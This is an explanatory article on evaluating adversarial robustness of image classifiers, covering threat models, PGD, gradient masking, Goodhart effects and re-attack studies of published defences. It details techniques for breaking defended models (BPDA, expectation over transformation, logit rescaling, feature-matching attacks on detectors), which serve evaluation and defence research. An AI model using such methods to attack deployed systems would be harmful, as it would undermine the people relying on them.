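# Research incentives and weak evaluation in adversarial robustness

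## What robust accuracy measures

Adversarial robustness research tries to build machine learning models that keep working when someone deliberately alters their inputs to make them fail. Much of it deals with image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the field back to work on fooling spam filters in 2004 and earlier. The field grew quickly after 2013, when groups led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently found an effective way to compute harmful changes to a neural network's inputs.

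Robust accuracy, the field's main measure of success, is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly whatever an attacker does within stated rules. Researchers usually cannot compute it exactly for a large network, so they estimate it by attacking the model. A weak attack can miss errors that a stronger one would find, which makes the estimate too high.

### An altered photograph

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, a neural network for classifying images, recognised a photograph of a panda but labelled it a gibbon after they added a faint pattern. A person sees no difference between the two pictures. The radiology review *Convolutional neural networks* reprints them and gives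 the network's confidence as 57.7% for "panda" before the change and 99.3% for "gibbon" after it.

The attacker calculates the pattern from the model, although it looks like static. Suppose a model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have an average size of m. An attacker who changes every input by a small amount ε, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, increases the total by εmn. A small colour image has thousands of inputs, so changes too faint to see can add up to a large change in the total. Random changes mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and his co-authors checked this by training networks to classify handwritten digits using images with random noise added. Those networks still misclassified between 86% and 90% of adversarial examples, about as many as a network trained without the noise.

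Ordinary testing reveals little about how a system performs under attack, because an attacker searches directly for failures that random trials are unlikely to find. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

### The attacker's rules

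An attacker with no limits can defeat any classifier, for instance by swapping the panda for a photograph of a gibbon. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which sets rules for the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's goal may be to cause any wrong answer or a specific one. In malware detection, for example, a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

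For images, the usual limit on an attacker's capabilities is a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. The most common rule applies this limit to each colour value separately. A standard digital image stores the red, green and blue of every pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker may change every number in the image, each by at most 8, or about 3% of the full range. A value of 120 can therefore become anything from 112 to 128. Mathematicians call this an ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") limit because it constrains only the largest single change.

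The budget of 8/255 is a convention. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses it for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and uses 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Such thresholds are meant to be small enough that no permitted change alters what the picture shows.

Real attackers have no reason to follow the convention. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which attackers made adversarial examples by cropping, masking and blurring images, with no sign of the optimisation methods researchers use. Carlini and his co-authors concede that small-change threat models match real threats poorly. They defend these models because a system that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against freer ones too, and because a precise rule makes a claim possible to refute. That seems right, but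 it means that a high score at 8/255 is necessary for robustness and nowhere near sufficient.

The last part of the threat model is what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker may use the model's full design and weights, including those of its defence. At the other extreme, a black-box attacker can do little more than submit inputs and read the answers. Security researchers assume white-box access, even though few companies give their weights to strangers. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Designs leak, and people can often reconstruct them from a system's behaviour. A defender may still keep a small secret, comparable to an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

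White-box testing is also more informative, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will withstand one with less, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

### A score that attacks can only estimate

With the rules fixed, robust accuracy has an exact definition. Take n test images, where image xᵢ has the correct label yᵢ, and write f(x) for the class that the model assigns to x. Then

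$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\,\big].$$

The bracket counts 1 if the model is right for every allowed change δ, and 0 if a single allowed change fools it.

Robust accuracy is hard to compute exactly because the classifier must be right for every permitted version of an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 whole-number settings for each, so the number of permitted versions of one image has about 3,780 digits. There are faster methods than checking each version, but Croce and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the network grows.

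Researchers estimate robust accuracy by running an attack and counting the images on which it fails. This tests only the changes the attack tries, not every allowed change. Any adversarial example the attack finds is a real failure, but if it misses one that exists, the image is wrongly counted as robust. A correctly run attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a poor attack gives a loose one.

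The standard search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, and on the gradient of the loss, which shows for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would make the answer worse. PGD moves every value one small step in the harmful direction, pulls back any value that has left the budget, recomputes the gradient and repeats:

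$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}),\,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, y the correct label, f_θ the model with weights θ, L the loss and α the step size. Π_ε is the projection that pulls the image back within the budget ε. With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a pixel value that starts at 120 and keeps getting pushed upwards goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and stays there. Attackers often begin from a random point inside the budget and restart several times, keeping the most damaging result. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, takes a single step the size of the whole budget.

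In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested one CIFAR-10 model in several ways at the same budget of 8/255, and the results clearly show how much the choice of attack matters.

| Attack on the same model | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, on the same network trained only on ordinary images | 86.0% |
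| PGD, 7 steps, on a separately trained copy of the model | 64.2% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

In the two transfer tests, the attacker computed the changes on a different network and then tried them on the model. The model is the same in every row. The single-step attack alone would have given a score ten points above the 45.8% from 20 steps of PGD, and even 45.8% is only an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% as their result.

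Sometimes arithmetic alone shows that a score is too high. One paper reported 70% accuracy with a budget of 0.7, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The paper tested its model only with FGSM.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find points with much higher loss. However, their evidence came from networks with informative gradients. Some defences make gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, an effect called gradient masking.

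In everyday use, people tend to blur the definition and the estimate. Durgule (2026) observes in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* that researchers typically measure robustness as accuracy under a fixed PGD attack. "Robust accuracy" in a results table then means accuracy against the attack the researchers ran, but a reader may well take it to mean accuracy against any attack the rules permit.

### Training against attacks, and proofs

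The most durable defence puts the attack inside the training process. In adversarial training, the developer makes fresh adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big].$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed change that does the most damage to the current model. The developer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights θ that keep this worst damage small on average over the data. In practice, the developer uses PGD to approximate the inner solution for each batch of images, then updates the weights on the altered images in the usual way.

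This kind of robustness lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The wider of the two networks that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% with ordinary training, about eight points more than the adversarially trained model in the table. The attack used in training also has to be strong. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained a digit classifier on single-step examples and cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets, networks trained this way learned to handle single-step examples but had no robustness against PGD. A developer who trains and tests with the same weak attack can therefore get an excellent score for a model with almost no resistance to a stronger attack.

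An attack-based score counts the images on which a particular search found no adversarial example, so it may overstate the true robust accuracy. The alternative is a certified score, which counts the images for which a mathematical proof rules out every adversarial example within the budget and is therefore a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

Certified accuracy is a safer measure than attack-based accuracy, but it tends to be lower. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 35.84% for its method, while *Auto-ART* (2026) lists an attack-based accuracy of 70.69% for one of the stronger publicly ranked models. These are different models, so the gap reflects both differences in their robustness and the limits of what can be proved. Other methods have certified more than 35.84%. According to *Learning Better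 Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the best certified results at this budget have come from a different family, Lipschitz-based methods, which limit how fast a network's output can change. Still, certified accuracy often falls far below a model's real robustness, especially when its developer did not train it for certification, and most of the field reports attack-based scores.

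### The charge against the field

Measured robust accuracy can err only upwards, which is a problem in a field where researchers usually test their own defences. They choose the attack, and a weak attack gives a higher score than a strong one. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most papers proposing defences were "quickly shown to be incorrect", and NIST gave a similar account in 2025. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, blame a narrow focus on improving benchmark numbers at the expense of rigorous testing.

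That charge combines four claims: that reported scores were often too high, that weak attacks were the reason, that standardised tests correct the problem, and that research incentives kept it going. Some of these could be true while others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The easiest question to settle is whether a reported score was too high. Someone attacks the same model under the stated threat model and finds adversarial examples that the original evaluation missed. Anyone can check the result by feeding the altered images to the model, without needing a theory of attacks. An attack that uses larger perturbations than the threat model allows may show that the defence has little practical use, but it doesn't show that the original score was too high.

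A defence can score lower on a second test for reasons other than a weak attack in the first. The first test might have contained a programming error, or the second team might have rebuilt the defence wrongly. The clearest evidence comes from tests that use the same model and change only the attack, as in the table above. Whether the first test was careless also depends on when the stronger attack became available. If it already existed when the first team published, they could have run it. If someone invented it two years later, the original score was still wrong, but it is hard to call the test careless.

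A standardised test uses a common attack, which makes scores comparable and prevents researchers from choosing the attack used on their own defence. But it may miss weaknesses that an attack designed for a particular defence would find, and once everyone adopts the test, researchers may learn to build models that do well on the common attack alone. The evidence therefore has to include further attacks on models that passed, and to account for what the test leaves out. RobustBench, for example, excludes several kinds of defence, including models with random components, because no standard attack reliably measures their robustness.

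The claim about incentives is the hardest to support because it concerns people's motives, which experiments on models do not measure. Carlini and colleagues, however, attribute much of the weak evaluation to the difficulty of testing security, and warn that researchers who have spent months building a defence readily convince themselves that it works. An honest mistake, wishful thinking and a deliberate choice of a weak test would all produce the same inflated score, which would collapse under a proper attack. Distinguishing between them would require knowing what reviewers ask for, what gets published and cited, and whether authors face any consequences when their defence is broken.

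## Theory: why a weak attack overstates robustness

Testing a classifier on 1,000 random photographs may overstate or understate its ordinary accuracy by a couple of points by chance, and a larger sample shrinks this error. Measured robust accuracy has the same sampling error, plus a second error from weak attacks that can only raise the score.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the second error a name and a definition. They write L(θ) for the true adversarial risk, which is the model's average loss when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. They write L̂(θ, f) for the average loss under one particular attack f. The difference is the model's obscurity to that attack:

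$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta,f)=L(\theta)-\hat{L}(\theta,f).$$

Obscurity cannot be negative, because the attack picks one of the allowed changes, and none of them does more damage than the worst one. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, obscurity is the share of images that the model gets wrong under some allowed change but right under the attack's change. Measured robust accuracy is therefore true robust accuracy plus obscurity. Testing 10,000 images instead of 1,000 measures this inflated accuracy more precisely but does not reduce the inflation.

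This argument assumes that a successful attack is easy to recognise, as it is with an image classifier. With language models, another model often judges whether an attack worked, and its errors can make the target look either more or less robust than it is.

### Why nobody simply computes the answer

Complexity theory helps explain why breaking a model is so much easier than proving it robust. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking robustness is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, a common type in which each unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. In a co-NP problem, a "no" answer always has a short proof, which here is a single altered image that fools the network. No known type of proof is similarly short for every robust network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

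The hardness proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle asks whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. The matching network can output n if such a combination exists, and at most n − 1 if it doesn't. Anyone with a fast way to find the network's highest output could therefore solve the puzzles quickly, which nobody knows how to do. The problem is hard because each unit's response bends at zero. If every unit passed on its weighted sum unchanged, the problem would reduce to linear programming, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out, and computers solve that efficiently.

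Even a rough answer can be hard to compute. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer to one version of the problem within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of hidden units.

These are worst-case results, so some networks may still be easy to check. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tests one example, a classifier of handwritten digits trained to make its robustness provable. Its developers had reported that it was robust on 96.38% of the test images. AutoAttack, the paper's fixed set of four attacks, lowered that figure to 93.96%. A certificate guarantees at least 93.32%, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples on at most 0.64% of the images.

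Few models have lower and upper bounds this close. When certified accuracy is far below accuracy under attack, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from a loose proof and how much from a weak attack.

### How the worse defence can rank first

A weak attack always errs upwards, but the size of the error differs between defences, and this difference causes most of the harm. Suppose we test two defences with the same attack on 100 images, of which each model classifies 90 correctly before the attack.

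| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 90 | 90 |
| Truly robust | 45 | 40 |
| Breakable | 45 | 50 |
| Breakable images that the attack finds | 27 | 10 |
| Measured robust accuracy | 63% | 80% |

Defence A is robust on five more images than defence B, but it scores 17 points lower under the weak attack. This is because the attack overstates A's robustness by 18 points and B's by 40.

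A little algebra shows where the reversal comes from. Let c be the accuracy before the attack, r the true robust accuracy and d the share of breakable images that the attack finds. The measured score is then

$$s = c - d\,(c-r).$$

The attack finds 60% of the breakable images for A but only 20% for B. Had it found 60% for both, B would have scored 60, and the ranking would have been right even though both scores were wrong. If two defences have the same ordinary accuracy, an attack that is equally weak against both narrows the gap between their scores but keeps them in order. The ranking can go wrong only if the attack is weaker against one defence than against the other.

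Under the formula, a defence can also raise its score without making any image more robust, by causing the attack to miss more of the vulnerable images, and this may be much easier than improving robustness. If A's developers made five more images truly robust, its score would rise from 63 to 66. If they instead cut the share of vulnerable images that the attack finds from 60% to 20%, it would rise to 81.

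Reversals like this have happened with real models. Croce and Hein re-tested two CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255. One model's robust accuracy fell from the reported 66.9% to 26.93%, while the other's fell from 62.5% to 59.53%.

### What happens when people pick the best score

In practice, a research group tries many variants of a defence, with different networks, settings and training schedules, and publishes the one that scores best. A high measured score can come from real robustness or from adversarial examples that the attack missed, so choosing the highest score selects for both.

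This is a case of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms. The simplest, called regressional, occurs whenever someone selects on an imperfect measure. Other mechanisms involve people who manipulate the measure, but this one affects honest researchers just as much.

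Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out how much of the goal survives the selection. They write the measured score M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ. Here G is true robustness and ξ is the share of images with missed adversarial examples, each counted from its average. If both follow a bell curve, then for a high threshold m

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M>m]\;\approx\;\frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)+\operatorname{Cov}(G,\xi)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)+\operatorname{Var}(\xi)+2\operatorname{Cov}(G,\xi)}\;m.$$

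Suppose, with invented numbers, that true robustness varies across a group's variants with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the share of misses varies independently with a standard deviation of 6 points. True robustness then accounts for 4/(4 + 36), or one tenth, of the variance in scores. A variant that scores ten points above the group's average is therefore, on average, one point more robust than the group.

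An image can't be both truly robust and a miss, so a variant with fewer robust images has more images that could be misses. This gives some reason to expect the two quantities to be negatively correlated. With a correlation of −0.5 in the same example, the fraction becomes −2/28, so a higher measured score predicts slightly lower robustness. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule this out in their bell-curve case by assuming that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, but that assumption need not hold in robustness research.

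How the discrepancy is distributed also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that when very large discrepancies are much more common than very large values of the goal, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because a percentage cannot exceed 100, but the same pattern can occur. Suppose a group tests twenty variants. Nineteen are truly robust on about 45% of images, and the attack misses another 5%, so they score about 50%. The twentieth is truly robust on only 30%, but it happens to defeat the attack on another 40%. It scores 70%, so the group publishes it even though it is the least robust of the twenty.

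A conference that favours high numbers makes the same kind of selection across groups, even if each group tried only one variant. Training against a particular attack can have the same effect, because it minimises L̂, which equals the true risk minus the obscurity. The optimiser can lower L̂ by making the model more robust or by making adversarial examples harder for that attack to find. Uesato and colleagues cite evidence that training against a single-step attack can do the latter.

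### Gradient masking

Models that defeat an attack without becoming robust mainly do so through gradient masking. A defence may spoil its gradients with steps that have no useful derivative, with randomness, or with computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The simplest way to mask gradients is just to multiply the model's outputs by a constant.

A classifier computes one number z for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the largest. To get the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for PGD, it first turns the logits into probabilities:

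$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad L=-\log p_y.$$

The gradient that the attacker follows is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{k\neq y}p_k\,\nabla_x z_k-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y .$$

Every term contains either a wrong class's probability or the amount by which the correct class's probability falls short of 1. Multiplying all logits by the same positive constant leaves the largest one largest, so no decision changes, but it pushes those quantities towards zero. With two classes:

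| Logits | Decision | Probability of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | first class | 0.12 |
| 50 and 30 | first class | about 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 500 and 300 | first class | about 10⁻⁸⁷ |

PGD in its usual image form uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient alone would not weaken it. But the 32-bit numbers that most networks use cannot represent anything as small as 10⁻⁸⁷, so the computer rounds it to zero, which has no sign, and the attack stays where it started. In the middle row, the wrong class's probability can still be represented, but the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1, and the last term of the gradient becomes zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses both kinds of error and proposes that the attacker correct for them by rescaling the logits by the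 gap between the two largest before computing the loss.

Croce and Hein tested the effect on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without division, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was almost entirely ineffective. Dividing the logits changed none of the model's decisions, but it was enough to make the robustness estimate much more accurate.

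On the full test set, the model classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly and 79.67% under a cross-entropy attack, which made it look almost perfectly robust. The complete AutoAttack suite reduced its accuracy to 40.22%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so they had not been misled. Gradient masking makes it easy to publish an inflated score, but a careful team can still avoid doing so.

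A defence can scale up a network's outputs unintentionally. Defensive distillation, an early defence, trained a network with its logits divided by a constant T and then dropped the division at test time, which made the logits T times larger. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) showed that an attacker who restored the division could break the network as easily as an undefended one.

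Ordinary training can have the same effect, because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the logits grow, even after the model gets every training image right. In 2024 Humayun and colleagues reported that networks became robust if training continued long after they had fitted their data. In *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026) reproduced this rise in robustness under PGD, then rescaled the logits so that no two differed by more than 20. CIFAR-10 networks trained with cross-entropy then showed almost no robustness. Using 64-bit precision only delayed the apparent robustness in these networks, because the logits eventually grew too large for that precision too. In smaller networks for handwritten digits, 64-bit precision removed the effect, although some of the 32-bit versions kept a little robustness even against the stronger attacks.

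*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes zero gradients in models that read marks on voting papers, again because of the limits of computer arithmetic.

Attacks that never use gradients can fail for a related reason. Many attacks on text classifiers change one word at a time and measure how the model's confidence changes. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, scaled up a film-review classifier's outputs until its confidence was almost always close to 100%. Its ordinary accuracy stayed at 88.96%, but its accuracy under a word-substitution attack rose from 20.42% to 59.29%. They traced a similar jump in a published training method to one step that made models overconfident. Most of these gains disappeared when the attacker first brought the confidence back to a normal level.

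A white-box attacker may do that, or divide the logits by any constant, because the rules allow full use of the model. The masked score is therefore wrong under the defender's own threat model.

### When the loss has the wrong maximum

Better arithmetic doesn't rescue an attack that is maximising the wrong thing. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call a loss inconsistent if an attack may fail even with a perfect optimiser that always finds the maximum. Cross-entropy itself can have this fault when there are three or more classes. Suppose the attacker can choose between just two altered versions of a photograph of a cat:

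| | Cat | Dog | Frog | Decision | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | cat | 0.92 |
| Version 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 | dog | 0.80 |

The second version fools the model, but the first has the higher loss because it lowers the probability of "cat" more. An attack that maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first and records the image as robust. More steps and more random starts would only make the attack more likely to pick the first version.

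One alternative, the margin loss, subtracts the correct class's logit from the largest logit among the other classes. It is positive exactly when the model is wrong, so the input that maximizes it is a successful attack whenever one exists. Masked gradients can still make that input hard to find.

The fault inflates measured robustness more when a defence has several parts and the loss covers only some of them. Uesato and colleagues studied a detector that rejects images if a second model finds them improbable. At a setting that wrongly rejected 1% of normal images, it caught 99.7% of the adversarial examples that PGD made by maximising a loss that ignored the detector. They then added the second model's measure of improbability to the loss, so that the attack looked for images that were both misclassified and probable, and the detector caught none of them. Tramèr and colleagues list five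 of the thirteen published defences they examined as illustrating the need for a consistent loss, though they chose the thirteen to show a variety of problems and not as a random sample.

### How large the error is

None of these arguments determines how large the error is. Uesato and colleagues did not expect adversarial training to hide a model's gradients, but they checked by attacking an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with a gradient-free method. Only 0.2% of images withstood PGD but not this attack. On the model by Atzmon and colleagues, the cross-entropy attack alone gave a score almost 40 points too high. The theory is equally compatible with most published scores resembling the first case or the second, and only attacks on the published defences can show which is closer to the truth.

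## Re-attack studies of published image defences

By 2017, so many attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed that some researchers were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked all ten detection methods proposed in the first seven papers on this approach.

Grosse and colleagues, for example, retrained a classifier of handwritten digits with an eleventh class for adversarial examples. The retrained classifier recognised 98.5% of the examples that Carlini and Wagner made by attacking the original. But the same attack succeeded every time when run directly on the retrained classifier, with changes only about 10% larger than before. Of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested, five added no robustness against an attacker who knew about them, three added a little, and two helped only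 on simple images such as digits.

The 98.5% figure was correct for an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists. A white-box test needs an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence under test.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied how common the problem was among defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They left out two defences that came with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. They attacked each of the remaining nine, which all claimed white-box robustness, under its own threat model.

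Seven of the nine defences appeared robust because of what Athalye and colleagues named obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking that results from a defence's design rather than from what a network learns in training. Obfuscated gradients take three forms, and Athalye and colleagues had a way to overcome each.

Some defences put the image through a step with no useful derivative. Guo and colleagues, for instance, tried storing colours more coarsely before classifying the picture. Suppose the step rounds each colour value to the nearest multiple of 10. Every value from 116 to 124 then becomes 120, so a tiny change to the input has no effect and the gradient is zero. Over larger distances, though, the rounded value follows the original closely. The remedy, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), exploits this. The attacker runs the real defence to get its answer, but computes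 the gradient as if the rounding had left the image alone. If g is the rounding step and f the classifier, then at an image x̂

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps, but over many steps it still finds adversarial examples.

Other defences rely on randomness. Xie and colleagues resized each image to a random size and added a random border. A gradient computed for one size and border may be of little use for the next. The remedy here is expectation over transformation, in which the attacker averages the gradient over many random transformations t:

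$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big].$$

Xie and colleagues considered an attack over a wide range of random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Their strongest test used a small, fixed set of patterns and left the model with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0% by averaging over the random choices, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten.

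The remaining obstacle is the vanishing or exploding gradient of a long computation. Defense-GAN, a defence for handwritten digits, searches for the closest picture that an image-generating network can produce and classifies that picture instead. An attacker can avoid computing a gradient through this search by using reparameterisation: the attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is the generator and z its input, and considers only pictures that the defence g should leave unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures, so a perfect version of Defense-GAN would have no robustness. Many of these examples fail against the real version because its search is imperfect. A BPDA attack fooled it only 45% of the time and was the only partial success among the attacks on the seven defences.

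The table compares reported and re-measured accuracy for six of the nine papers. A budget of 0.031 is practically the same as 8/255.

| Defence | Images and budget | Reported | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (Guo and colleagues) | ImageNet, limit on average change | over 60% | 0% |
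| Random resizing (Xie and colleagues) | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

The two defences whose figures held up both use adversarial training, and their developers had tested both with strong multi-step attacks. Cascade adversarial training also shows that an honest test can make a defence look bad by comparison. Its reported 16% is far below the 80% reported for thermometer encoding, but the 80% was 50 points too high.

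Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, using their own attack for such inputs. That attack was weak. Under a stronger one, the model's accuracy fell to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieves by itself. The developers' own results had hinted at the weakness, because adversarial examples made on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack, which had far more information, lowered it only to 80%.

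Athalye and colleagues made a mistake of their own with another of the nine defences, stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units in the network. They reported reducing its accuracy to 0%. Two years later, Dhillon, the defence's lead developer, and Carlini, one of its attackers, published a correction, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). They explain that Carlini had rebuilt the defence without a step that averages its answers over several runs. To keep its ordinary accuracy at about 83% without that step, Carlini had to double a setting that controls how many units stay on, which weakened the defence.

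The published attack failed against the correct version of the defence. Even after 10,000 steps, it produced the intended wrong answer less than half the time. Dhillon and Carlini then tried an attack that ran the real defence but ignored the pruning when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. The original verdict was therefore right, but for two years it had been based on an experiment that didn't support it. Dhillon and Carlini found the error only because both teams had released their code.

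### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Developers in 2020 had much less excuse for weak evaluations than those in 2018, who ran their tests before BPDA existed. By then, nearly every new defence came with an adaptive attack by its own developers. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Using only well-known techniques, they showed that all thirteen were substantially less robust than claimed.

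A common fault was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Roth and colleagues, for instance, proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how much the model's scores shift, on the theory that adversarial examples are less stable than normal images. They reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. They tried PGD with averaging over the noise, which makes adversarial examples more stable. However, PGD also makes the model abnormally confident in its wrong answer, which sets off the detector too.

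Tramèr and colleagues made their adversarial examples imitate normal images. To attack a photograph of a cat, for example, they picked an ordinary photograph of a dog and searched for a small change to the cat photograph that gave it the same logits as the dog photograph. The model was then no more confident than it would be about a real dog. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the results. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none. Hosseini and colleagues had independently developed a very similar attack.

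### k-Winners-Take-All

One of the thirteen defences masks its gradients on purpose. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao et al., 2019) proposed that each layer of a network keep only its k largest outputs and set the rest to zero, where k is a fixed share of the layer's size. With a share of 0.1, the strongest setting it reported, a layer of 1,000 units keeps 100.

Take a layer with four units and k = 2:

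| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| After selection | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| Before selection, image slightly altered | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| After selection, image slightly altered | 0.90 | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |

The alteration moved two outputs by only 0.01 each, but after selection one fell from 0.51 to 0 and the other rose from 0 to 0.51. Such jumps occur in every layer, so the model's final scores also jump as the image changes. An attacker's gradient describes the scores only up to the next jump. Xiao and colleagues wrote that their function "purposely invalidates the neural network model's gradient". Earlier work had argued that this kind of masking could never be a real defence. Tramèr and colleagues picked this defence because it would overturn that common view if it worked.

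Xiao and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. They reported a robust accuracy of 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. Their white-box attacks, including PGD, ran for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. They also tried adversarial examples from a separately trained copy of the network, and argued that this was the strongest attack available to an attacker who can't use gradients.

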